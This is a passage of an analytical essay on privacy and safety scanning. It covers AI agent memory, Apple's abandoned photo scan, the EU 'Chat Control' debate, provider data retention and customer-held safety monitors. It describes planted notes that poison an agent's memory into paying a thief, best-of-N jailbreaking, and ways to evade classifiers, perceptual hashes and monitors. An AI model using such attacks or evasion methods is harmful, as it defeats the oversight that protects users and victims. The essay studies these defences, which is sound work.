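One could object that recipients have always been free to keep letters, write diaries or paste a message into ChatGPT. Knodel and colleagues answer that pasting a message is one person's deliberate act, while a built-in assistant makes disclosure routine. They add that a messaging company breaks its own promise of confidentiality when it builds in an assistant. This second point doesn't apply to an independent agent like OpenClaw, whose maker promised Ana nothing. The first point still applies, because an assistant can copy every chat it reads without its owner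 deciding that any particular message is worth keeping.

Signal has started to restrict such agents. Its president, Whittaker (2026), writes in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that agents built into operating systems scan the screen, and calls this an existential threat to Signal. In 2025, Signal blocked screenshots on Windows 11 so that Microsoft's Recall could not store pictures of people's chats. In November 2026, it announced similar measures against the agents in Apple's iOS 27, and against assistants on versions of Android where it can detect them trying to read the screen.

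Klosowski (2026) reports in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* that the protection is on by default. This matters because Ana can't change the settings on the bookkeeper's phone, where her message is exposed. But blocking the screen presumably doesn't stop the phone's owner from copying the message into the assistant by hand.

The companies that build these agents have mostly answered privacy concerns by limiting the data they receive. After criticism of Recall in 2024, Microsoft made it optional and said that its screenshots would stay encrypted on the user's computer. Apple handles simpler requests on the device and sends harder ones to sealed hardware. These measures address the fear that the company will read the data, but they give Ana no say, because the bookkeeper turns the feature on. The companies could fairly argue that an assistant that can't see messages can't find the address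 a friend sent yesterday, and that people are entitled to help with their own correspondence.

A sensible compromise would let the agent use a message for the current task without saving it. Agent makers could turn off lasting memory for encrypted chats by default and require the owner's approval for exceptions. If the agent saves a note, it could record the message's expiry date and delete the note and anything derived from it on that date. An owner who controls the software could still remove these limits.

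Local memory with a local model would keep Ana's illness private from every company involved, but it would also give her less protection against the assistant's owner. If the bookkeeper were an abusive former partner who used the assistant to keep a file on her movements, Ana would want somebody to notice. She can't report a file she doesn't know about, and a company that could find it by searching assistants' memories could also read about her chemotherapy.

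## Scanning on the user's device

Client-side scanning seems to let a company look for a file like the one on Ana without reading everything else. Software on the device checks the owner's content against a list or a set of rules and reports only the matches. Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021, to find photographs of child sexual abuse, but withdrew it before it had scanned anybody's photos.

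### How Apple's photo scan would have worked

Cloud companies commonly searched uploaded photos on their own servers. Apple wanted to do part of the search on the phone, just before a photo went to its iCloud Photos service:

1. Child protection organisations gave Apple fingerprints of abuse images they had already identified. Apple would use a fingerprint only if organisations in at least two countries had supplied it.
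2. Apple scrambled, or "blinded", the list with a secret number and put the result on every phone. Owners couldn't read the list or test their photos against it.
3. The phone computed each photo's fingerprint with NeuralHash, a neural network that reduces a picture to 96 bits. Unlike an ordinary hash, NeuralHash usually gives the same result when somebody has resized a picture or altered its colours.
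4. The phone uploaded the photo with an encrypted "safety voucher", which held the fingerprint and a small copy of the picture. Apple's server could open the voucher's outer layer only if the photo was on the list.
5. Each matching voucher also held one share of a key to the inner layer. The server needed 30 shares from one account to recover the key. Phones also sent dummy vouchers, so Apple couldn't count an account's real matches below 30.
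6. Once an account reached 30, the server could open the small copies of the matching photos. A second fingerprinting method would check them, and then a person would look at them. If that person confirmed the match, Apple would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The blinded matching in step 4 uses points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working out afterwards which number somebody used is practically impossible. Let α be Apple's secret number, G a public point, and H(x) the point that stands for fingerprint x. Apple gives every phone L = αG and, for each listed fingerprint u, the blinded entry P = αH(u). For a photo with fingerprint x, the phone looks up the corresponding position in the list, picks two random numbers β and γ, and computes:

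Q = βH(x) + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone locks the voucher with a key made from S, and sends Apple the voucher and Q. Apple's server multiplies Q by α, which gives βαH(x) + γαG. If the photo is on the list, P equals αH(x), so this result equals S and the voucher opens. Otherwise the result is unrelated to S, and the voucher stays locked. The phone doesn't have α, so its owner can't tell which happened.

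The threshold in step 5 uses simpler mathematics. Suppose a key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. One point on the line gives no information about the key, but two points determine the line and therefore the key. Apple used a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

### One account in a trillion

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. The chance is that low mainly because an account is flagged only if it has at least 30 matches. In Apple's own test, three of 100 million harmless photos matched the list. If the real rate were far worse, at one in a million, someone with a million photos should expect one false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of that person having 30 or more is less than 1 in 10³².

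But false matches in a photo library aren't quite independent. A parent may take 40 nearly identical pictures of a baby in the bath, and if NeuralHash wrongly matches one of them, it will probably match many of the others. A human reviewer should catch the mistake, but would have to look at a family's photos of a naked child to do so.

The calculation also leaves out deliberate attacks. Less than two weeks after the announcement, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a copy of NeuralHash extracted from Apple's operating system. Within hours, Cory Cornelius, a security researcher, had produced a grey, noisy image with the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. Brad Dwyer, who runs a computer vision company, then looked for accidental collisions in ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.4 million pictures. Out of roughly a trillion possible pairs, he found two pairs of different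 pictures with the same fingerprint, one of them a nail and a ski. Accidental errors were therefore about as rare as Apple had said.

The deliberate collisions were more worrying, because an attacker might send a victim 30 innocent-looking pictures that match the list. Apple replied that the published version wasn't the final one, and that the second fingerprinting method would stop such pictures. The attacker would also need the fingerprint of a listed image. The blinding hides these fingerprints, but anyone who already has the illegal image can compute its fingerprint.

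Evading the scan is easier than framing somebody. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) showed that slight changes to a picture could give it a different NeuralHash. An offender could make these changes before uploading the picture.

Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it introduced Advanced Data Protection. In a 2023 letter to a child safety group, Apple argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Critics had made the same argument in 2021, when Apple replied that its safeguards were sufficient.

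### The argument in *Bugs in Our Pockets*

The fullest case against the idea is *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Abelson, Anderson and twelve other computer scientists, many of whom had also written *Keys Under Doormats*. Its main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A scanner on a device can in principle reach everything stored there, including what the owner never shares.
2. A company can change what the scanner looks for remotely, and owners can't check a secret list.
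3. Governments will press companies to look for more.
4. Only a policy therefore limits the search, and policies change.
5. Offenders have the scanner on their own devices, where they can study it and learn to evade it.
6. Client-side scanning therefore puts everyone's privacy at risk and gives the police uncertain help in return.

Apple's plan covered only photos on their way to iCloud, so one might object that premise 1 doesn't apply to it. According to the paper, Apple chose this limit and could drop it in a later version of the software. That is true, but Apple can already change any part of an iPhone's software with an update. With the scanner in place, a government could ask for a longer list instead of asking a company to build a surveillance tool. A company that has said the tool can't be built safely is in a better position to refuse than one that already runs it.

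Apple answered premise 2 with the rule about two countries and a published fingerprint of the whole blinded list. Owners could compare that fingerprint with the one on their phones to confirm that everybody had the same list. This would expose a special list for one dissident, but it wouldn't show what was on the common list.

Levy and Robinson, who had proposed adding silent participants to encrypted chats, replied in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They object to judging every use of client-side scanning at once, because sharing known abuse images is a different problem from an adult grooming a child, and each needs its own technique and safeguards. They find no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many of these cases. For example, child protection groups in several countries could jointly manage the list of known images, so that no single government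 could add to it.

Joint management of the list protects well against a government that quietly adds entries, but less well against one that passes a law ordering companies to use a second list. The British notice to Apple over encrypted backups is a reason to take that second risk seriously.

Levy and Robinson discuss language models that run on the device and look for warning signs of grooming in a conversation. *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (Anderson, 2022) responds that such models make too many mistakes, and that protecting children depends much more on local police and social workers.

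The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that compiles fingerprints of abuse images, disputes the low estimate of the benefits. It wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and protective of privacy, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). The evidence largely supports the IWF on known images, since a scanner will catch careless offenders even if careful ones evade it. But its privacy claim depends on the list staying limited to those images, and *Bugs in Our Pockets* disputes that it will.

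### The European regulation

The EU has been arguing about that limit since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that its opponents call "Chat Control". The original proposal included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted content, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament rejected this in 2023, and the member states eventually did too.

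The three institutions still wanted different laws, according to *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026). The Commission wanted the power to make companies search all their users' content, Parliament wanted to require searches of suspects only, and the member states wanted to let companies search voluntarily. By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content, and Meister concluded that client-side scanning had probably been dropped.

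A separate, temporary law allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, which EU privacy rules would otherwise forbid. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, Parliament voted by 311 to 228 in March 2026 against extending it, and it expired after 3 April. Meister reports that some large companies kept scanning anyway. The member states then sent Parliament a new version. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a blog post with later updates, quotes the July vote as 314 against the law and 276 in favour. The law still passed, because rejecting it at that stage required 361 votes.

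Regulation 2026/1881 runs until 3 April 2028 and doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan voluntarily.

The permanent law is still under negotiation, and much of the dispute concerns what companies may look for. At least nine governments want to allow voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. Parliament wants searches for known images only, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. A company can find known images by matching fingerprints, but it needs a classifier to interpret content when searching for new images or grooming.

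The member states fear that searching only individual suspects would find fewer images, as Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. One compromise would require companies to submit "search plans", apparently descriptions of their technology and their safeguards against errors. Before the September talks, even the German negotiators didn't know what the term meant, and they rejected the plans.

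The law may also cover encrypted content again. Reuter describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings until the end of the year. It would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the next negotiations with Parliament are due on 8 December. Reuter considers an agreement that day far from certain. If there is none, the temporary law stays in force until April 2028.

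Both sides have stepped up their campaigns. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have signed an open letter asking the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the IWF has told the Irish government that children's safety online is at risk unless the parties agree without delay.

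The proposal targets companies that host content or carry messages, so a memory folder that never leaves a laptop would probably fall outside it. A synced copy on a company's server might count as hosted content. The negotiations are still useful evidence about premise 3 because they show pressure in both directions. Most of the institutions gave up on scanning encrypted messages after years of protest, but a proposal reopened the question within six months of the provisional agreement.

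### Matching a planted note

An agent maker could try Apple's approach on agent memory, with a list of planted notes in place of abuse images. The first difficulty is that an agent rewrites what it reads, whereas a photo stays much the same as people share it. After reading the same malicious email, one assistant may store "this supplier's invoices are pre-approved" and another "pay the paper supplier on receipt", and a fingerprint of the first note won't match the second.

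Embeddings could serve the same purpose as NeuralHash and match both sentences, because they represent a text's meaning. But as with remote deletion, even text that matches perfectly may be a genuine instruction at another firm.

Searching for the attacker's own text would be better. The March email should still be on the laptop if the assistant keeps its transcripts. An attacker who mails thousands of firms may send them all the same words, though a more careful one can have a language model write a different email for each firm. Even then, some attacks need one detail to stay the same, such as the address where stolen data is sent. The bookkeeper's planted note contains no such detail, but the June invoice contains the thief's bank account number. A check at the moment of payment might therefore catch the theft even if a search of memory misses the note.

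Apple's threshold of 30 matches doesn't suit a scan for planted notes either. People who collect abuse images often have many of them, so Apple could ignore the first 29 matches. But one planted note was enough to cost the bookkeeper's firm its money, so a scan for planted notes has to act on a single match and can't guard against false matches by waiting for more.

A scan that protects the owner doesn't need a secret list. Apple had to hide its list from the people it was looking for, but an agent maker can publish the thief's account number so that every owner can check what the software is looking for. Attackers would also learn that somebody had noticed the account, though they would find that out anyway once the payments stopped. They would then open another one.

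### Judging what the owner intends

When the device's owner is the wrongdoer, the scanner usually has no list of known material to match against. Each fraudster writes different notes, so the scanner needs a classifier that estimates whether a note shows a harmful plan. A bookkeeper's list of firms to bill for paper that will never arrive looks like any other customer list. Stolen passwords in one agent's memory may resemble passwords that a security tester has permission to use. A person reading the notes would often be unsure too, because the facts that make them criminal are not in the file.

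Such a classifier would also be easy to evade. Its weights have to be on the device, so the owner can privately try different wordings until one passes. If the classifier is a language model, the owner can add a note claiming that the list comes from a training exercise.

The larger problem is that serious misuse is rare. Suppose 10 million devices run a scan and the owners of 100 of them are misusing their agents. If the scan flags 90% of those 100 devices and 0.1% of the rest, it finds 90 real cases and wrongly flags about 10,000 innocent devices, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

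The same calculation gives much better results for a planted note that has reached many people. The table below assumes 10 million devices and 90% detection throughout. The other figures are invented for illustration.

| What the scan looks for | Affected devices | False alarms | Real cases flagged | Innocent devices flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, with a classifier | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
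| Misuse, with a far better classifier | 100 | 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A planted note, with a classifier | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| A planted note, by exact matching | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 9,000 | 10 | 99.9% |

For misuse, cutting false alarms a hundredfold still leaves more wrong flags than right ones. Repeating the scan would flag more innocent owners, about 119,000 in a year if it ran monthly and its errors were independent. The true number would be lower, because the classifier will probably repeat its mistakes on the same notes.

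A supporter of scanning could reply that a flag only starts a review. At 15 minutes each, reviewing some 10,000 flags would take about 2,500 hours, which a large company can easily staff. But to find 90 people who had done something wrong, employees would read the private notes of 10,000 who had not. Some people would accept that to uncover plans to kill, but probably few would accept it to uncover invoice fraud.

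The 90% detection rate would also fall as offenders removed the scanner. If half of the 100 offenders did so, it would find 45 of them and still flag 10,000 innocent people. Real error rates are hard to find, although the EU may soon have some for messages. According to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), companies scanning under the temporary law must publish their error rates and their numbers of matches and false positives from February 2027. Those figures won't transfer directly to agent memory, but they should show how well classifiers perform on real conversations.

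### What separates antivirus from surveillance

Hundreds of millions of people already run antivirus software, and few object to it. The software checks the files on their computers against a list of known threats that a company updates remotely, and sometimes flags unlisted files that look suspicious. It is technically much like the scanner described in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, but the two differ in who sets the rules, who receives the result, and whether the owner can switch the scan off.

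| Scan | Who sets the rules | Who receives the result | Can the owner switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software | A company the owner chose | The owner, and often that company | Yes |
| Apple's 2021 plan | Apple, from lists by child protection groups | Apple, then the US reporting centre | Only by not using iCloud Photos |
| A search for planted notes | The agent maker, with a public list | The owner | Yes |
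| A search for misuse | A developer or a government | A developer or the police | No |

Few scans fall entirely on one side. Many antivirus products send suspicious files to their makers, and an owner who never checks the settings may not know it. Under Apple's plan, an owner could have avoided the scan by not uploading photos to iCloud. Apple's Communication Safety feature, which warns children about nude pictures, uses Apple's rules but keeps the result on the device, and a parent can turn it off. A reader quoted by Tsai points out that this feature wouldn't achieve the EU law's aim, because it protects children from receiving or sending nudity and doesn't look for adults who share abuse images.

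Who receives the result is probably the most important of the three tests. A false alarm that only the owner sees takes a minute to deal with, but one that reaches a company or the police can lead to a lost account or an investigation. A scanner that can't send results to anyone else is also much less useful to a government that wants to expand the list of material it looks for.

### Applying the tests to compromise and misuse

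A scan for compromise can pass all three tests and still work. The bookkeeper wants to find the planted note, so the agent maker doesn't need to hide the rules or force anyone to run the scan. The agent maker can publish the scanner's code and list, and the software can show any match only to the bookkeeper. Most owners would presumably leave such a scan on, as they do with antivirus software.

The agent maker doesn't learn how far the attack has spread, but it can ask owners to volunteer to report matches. If 1% of the 10 million owners agree and the planted note has reached 10,000 devices, about 100 of those devices should belong to volunteers. At 90% detection, the agent maker would receive about 90 reports, enough to reveal a mass attack if the volunteers resemble other owners. Volunteers may be more careful than most owners, in which case the reports would understate the spread. Because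 the owners consent, such reports also avoid most of the trouble with Europe's rule on reading people's devices.

A small, targeted attack would escape this count. If somebody planted the note on only 50 laptops, the agent maker should expect reports from at most one volunteer, and often from none. Each victim's own scanner could still find the note, but only after somebody had discovered the attack and the note had been added to the list.

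A scan for misuse can't pass the tests, because an owner who can switch it off will do so before planning a fraud. If only that owner sees the result, it warns them to hide the notes better. A hidden scan that reports to a company would catch some careless people, but it would also produce false alarms and create all the risks that *Bugs in Our Pockets* warns about. If a government required the scan, American courts might treat each one as a search without a warrant.

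Even a compulsory scan works only if the owner cannot change the software. Apple could count on this to some extent, because few people alter an iPhone's operating system. An agent like OpenClaw is open-source, so anyone who can edit a program can remove the scanner and compile the rest. To prevent that, a government would have to require computers to block modified agents, or require the scan in the operating system. Either rule would restrict what millions of honest people can run on their own machines, and a fraudster could still move the memory folder to an older laptop.

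An owner might also worry that a scan introduced to find planted notes will later look for misuse. The change would need only a new list of things to look for and a line of code that sends the result elsewhere. An agent maker can make a secret change harder by keeping the scanner in a separate program with no network access and by publishing a fingerprint of every version so that researchers can compare it with the public code. These measures would not stop a government from ordering the change, but owners could see that it had happened and switch the scan off.

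## Safety checks on data the customer keeps

One way to check content without collecting it is to scan the owner's device. Another, when the model runs on a company's servers, is for the developer's software to check the requests while the customer keeps the records.

Business customers pressed for this because many had bought zero data retention, a contract term under which a model provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare it with later requests. The term also has exceptions. For example, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) advises buyers to ask whether "zero" also covers metadata and safety signals.

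### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. The rule did not affect people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Sending 300 variations in an afternoon looks like an attack, even though any one of them may look like an odd question. Anthropic also wanted to find espionage and extortion campaigns.

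According to Anthropic, its business customers generally accepted this reasoning, but many still couldn't use the models. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Some firms must also strictly limit who can read privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers were not among those permitted.

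Willing reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting models from several companies, had a further complaint. Security analysts at Securosis pointed out that the only permitted setting for the new models sent prompts and answers out of Amazon's systems to Anthropic, and argued that Amazon was no longer a neutral broker. InfoQ (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic asked Amazon to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 has since returned on different terms. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon now stores the retained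 data itself, carries out any human review, and does not share the data with Anthropic.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic called data retention essential for defending against attacks that span several requests. Anthropic also predicted in the report that requiring retention would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

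### Two designs that leave the content with the customer

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the automated check finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can choose to show OpenAI the content, for example in an appeal.

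OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in a later one about remote access and which security tools can detect it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says the early testers include Microsoft and Databricks.

Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its own rule, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September. The records are stored in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, including work on cyber or biological attacks, and for signs that somebody has stolen the customer's login credentials. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to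 review anything.

Until the new system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for their internal applications. On Bedrock, this arrangement ends on 31 December 2026. After that, according to AWS, all traffic will be kept for up to 30 days, though customers in the new programme should be able to use their own storage and keys.

Anthropic's system is now in public beta but does not yet cover Microsoft's cloud (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November that businesses could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The system's alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or responses, so an investigator has to look up the conversations in the firm's own storage.

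OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. It planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it doesn't appear to have published the paper. By late November, Private Safety Processing was one of two parts of Private Intelligence, a package for businesses, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The other part, Private Inference, runs the model itself in sealed hardware. OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers on 25 November.

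| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells access | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in a rented cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company; some customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
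| What runs the check | Automated systems at Anthropic or the cloud company | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on Bedrock and Google's service |
| What signal goes to whom | Flagged conversations go to approved reviewers | Category and severity go to OpenAI; the full alert goes to the customer | A Safety Case without prompts or responses goes to the customer |
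| Who reviews it | Anthropic staff, or Amazon staff on Bedrock | The customer; OpenAI decides on penalties from the signal | The customer |

### Does the developer have to read the records?

The third premise of the general argument for central records was that the developer must be able to read them. In both new designs, the developer's employees can't open the content, but its software has to. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* warns customers not to confuse employee access with software access, because software has to decrypt text before scanning it, wherever the text is stored.

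Customer-managed keys give a customer less protection than end-to-end encryption would. A cloud service typically keeps the key, and the customer gives other programs permission to use it. The customer can see each use in a log and withdraw the permission. This protects well against a curious employee or a break-in at the developer, but the monitoring software still reads everything it has permission to check.

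For detection, the premise is true only of software. This conclusion rests mostly on the companies' descriptions, since neither has shown how many attacks its design catches compared with a system that stores everything centrally. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who considers the approach entirely feasible because security tools have relied on derived signals for a generation. He thinks the hard part is verifying that it works as promised.

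Anthropic's conduct is also evidence. In August it called retention essential, but in September it gave selected customers several months of zero retention on the same class of model. Perhaps it judged that banks and hospitals were unlikely to run hacking campaigns. It also had a strong commercial reason to give way, because businesses provide most of its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

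Somebody has to decide whether each alert is correct. Anthropic agrees that a human reviewer still helps by confirming real misuse and dismissing false alarms. The customer may be better at this than the developer. When a professional security tester triggers an alert, Anthropic's reviewers can see a break-in attempt but may not know whether anyone authorised it, which the tester's employer can check in the contract.

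Leaving records with customers hinders the developer more when it investigates a whole campaign. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days connecting about 30 targets and warning the victims. If each customer kept its own records, Anthropic would have to request them one customer at a time. According to Gogia, Anthropic wanted enough content in August to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold only the alert. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the investigative work to the customer but does not reduce it.

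A developer can probably detect a good deal of misuse without letting its staff read customers' records, but tracing an attack that reaches many customers will be much harder.

### When the customer is the misuser

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm is a front for fraud and has somehow been accepted into one of these programmes. Under Anthropic's design, the alert goes to the fraudsters, who learn from it which activity to disguise. Under OpenAI's design, they get the same alert, but OpenAI also receives the category and severity and can close the account.

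OpenAI would have to make that decision without seeing the conversations. If the firm appealed, it could share the harmless ones and withhold the rest. OpenAI could insist on seeing all the conversations that triggered the alert, but then an innocent law firm might have to choose between protecting its clients' confidentiality and keeping its account.

Anthropic has other defences. Its *Covered Models* says that customers with temporary zero retention remain subject to real-time classifiers and enforcement systems, and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement after misuse. These defences can stop a request that is dangerous by itself, but they are weakest against tasks divided among several requests, which the 30-day rule was meant to catch. Screening customers probably helps more, because a criminal group would struggle to pass as a large bank.

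A dishonest customer might also delete or edit the records before the check runs. The developer can make this hard to hide because every request passes through its servers. It could compute a fingerprint of each exchange as it happens and keep only the fingerprint. If a record later went missing or no longer matched its fingerprint, the developer would know and could refuse further service. Tampering is harder to detect in a log on a laptop, where the owner controls the software that writes the entries.

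Misuse by one employee of an honest firm is probably more common than misuse by a firm that is criminal as a whole. When one employee is responsible, the alert reaches people who want to stop the misuse, unless the employee runs the security team.

### Ignored alerts and linked accounts

Even an honest customer can fail to act on an alert. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank has people for this, but at a smaller firm an alert about a stolen login could sit unread over a long weekend while a thief uses the login to attack somebody else. The victim would have no contract with the firm and no way to know about the alert.

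Amazon's terms for Bedrock suggest a remedy. They let Amazon ask a customer to explain suspicious activity and suspend access if the customer doesn't answer. A developer could do the same without reading any content, because it would need to know only that a severe alert had gone unanswered for, say, three days.

Attackers who spread their work over several customers are harder to detect. Suppose thieves have stolen logins from eight companies and use each login for a single step of an intrusion. Each company's records contain one slightly suspicious session, and no company may read another's records. Together the sessions could identify the attack, but the developer's software could combine them only if every customer allowed it to carry information from one store to another.

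OpenAI receives signals from all its customers, but a category and a severity are probably not enough to show which signals are related. Eight low-severity alerts for network scanning could come from one group or from eight unrelated employees. Signals would be easier to match if they also included a hash of something attackers tend to reuse, such as the address of the server that receives stolen data. However, OpenAI would learn a little more about its customers from each added detail.

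Anthropic's arrangement creates another gap. Amazon and Google run the checks for customers who use Claude through their services, and they keep the data in their own systems. If a group bought access through both clouds and directly from Anthropic, the traces of its activity would be split among three operators.

Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't stated the length of the monitoring window. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* put it at 30 days, which would again be too short for the bookkeeper's case. But the customer owns the storage, so a firm could presumably keep copies for longer and search them once the fraud was discovered.

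### Sealed hardware that proves what it runs

Customers have so far had to trust the developer's account of what its monitoring software does with their data. Confidential computing could replace some of that trust. It processes data in sealed hardware, of the kind the chat service Tinfoil uses, and the hardware provides proof of which software it is running. This proof is called remote attestation.

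Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, works roughly like this:

1. Apple publishes the software for its servers and puts a fingerprint of each version in a public log. Entries can be added to the log but not removed.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip.
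3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If both are in order, it encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
4. The server answers the request and deletes the data. Its software gives Apple's staff no way to log in and look around.

The request also passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address. Without the relay, someone inside Apple might steer one person's requests to a server they had tampered with.

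WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta announced in 2025, applies the same idea to tasks such as summarising unread messages. The phone checks the server's fingerprint against a log kept by an outside company. Apple's users have to trust Apple for both hardware and software because it designs its own server chips, whereas Meta uses chips from AMD and Nvidia, so a dishonest Meta would also have to defeat another company's hardware. But in October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break such protections with equipment costing from about $50 to under $1,000, using attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail.

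Apple and Meta built these systems to answer requests privately, but the same hardware could run a safety-checking program. The program would read the customer's records inside the sealed machine and send out only a short signal. Attestation would let the customer confirm that the machine was running this program.

The size of the signal limits what a rigged checker could leak. If each signal gives one of eight categories and one of four severities, there are 32 possible signals, so each carries at most five bits. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so leaking one would take at least 11 signals. A programmer might also hide information in the signals' timing, which is a reason to send them on a fixed schedule.

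Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. Someone still has to inspect each version, and a safety classifier needs frequent updates as attackers change their methods. The developer may also want to keep the classifier secret so that attackers can't practise against it. As a compromise, independent auditors could inspect the secret parts, while anyone could inspect the code that limits what leaves the machine.

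OpenAI is working on these problems. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but has given no date.

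### Counting attacks without identifying devices

Sometimes an agent's developer only needs to know how common an attack is. If a planted note has reached thousands of laptops, the developer should publish a warning and ship a fix, and it can do both without knowing which laptops are affected.

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects, can provide the number. The agent maker asks every device whether its memory contains the planted note, and the device flips a virtual coin. It gives the true answer if the coin lands heads; otherwise it flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. An affected device therefore answers yes 75% of the time, and a clean one 25% of the time.

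Suppose 10,000 of 10 million devices have the note. If none did, the agent maker would expect 2,500,000 yes answers. With 10,000 affected devices it should expect 2,505,000. The extra 5,000 are half the number of affected devices, so doubling them gives the estimate:

affected devices ≈ 2 × (yes answers − total devices ÷ 4)

The coin flips add noise, so the estimate will typically be off by about 2,700 devices. The agent maker might get 7,000 or 13,000 instead of 10,000, but either number is accurate enough to show that a mass attack is under way.

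A single answer reveals very little. The chance that a device has the note is 0.1% before it replies and 7,500 in 2,505,000, or about 0.3%, after it answers yes. Roughly 997 of every 1,000 devices that answer yes don't have the note and said yes only because of a coin flip, so the agent maker can't use the answers to send help to the affected owners, and the police can't use them to pick out a suspect.

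This protection disappears if the device flips new coins for the same question every day. After 30 days, an affected device would have reported yes about 22 times and a clean one about seven times, which is enough to tell them apart. To prevent this, the device has to save its first answer and repeat it, as Google's RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from the Chrome browser, did in 2014.

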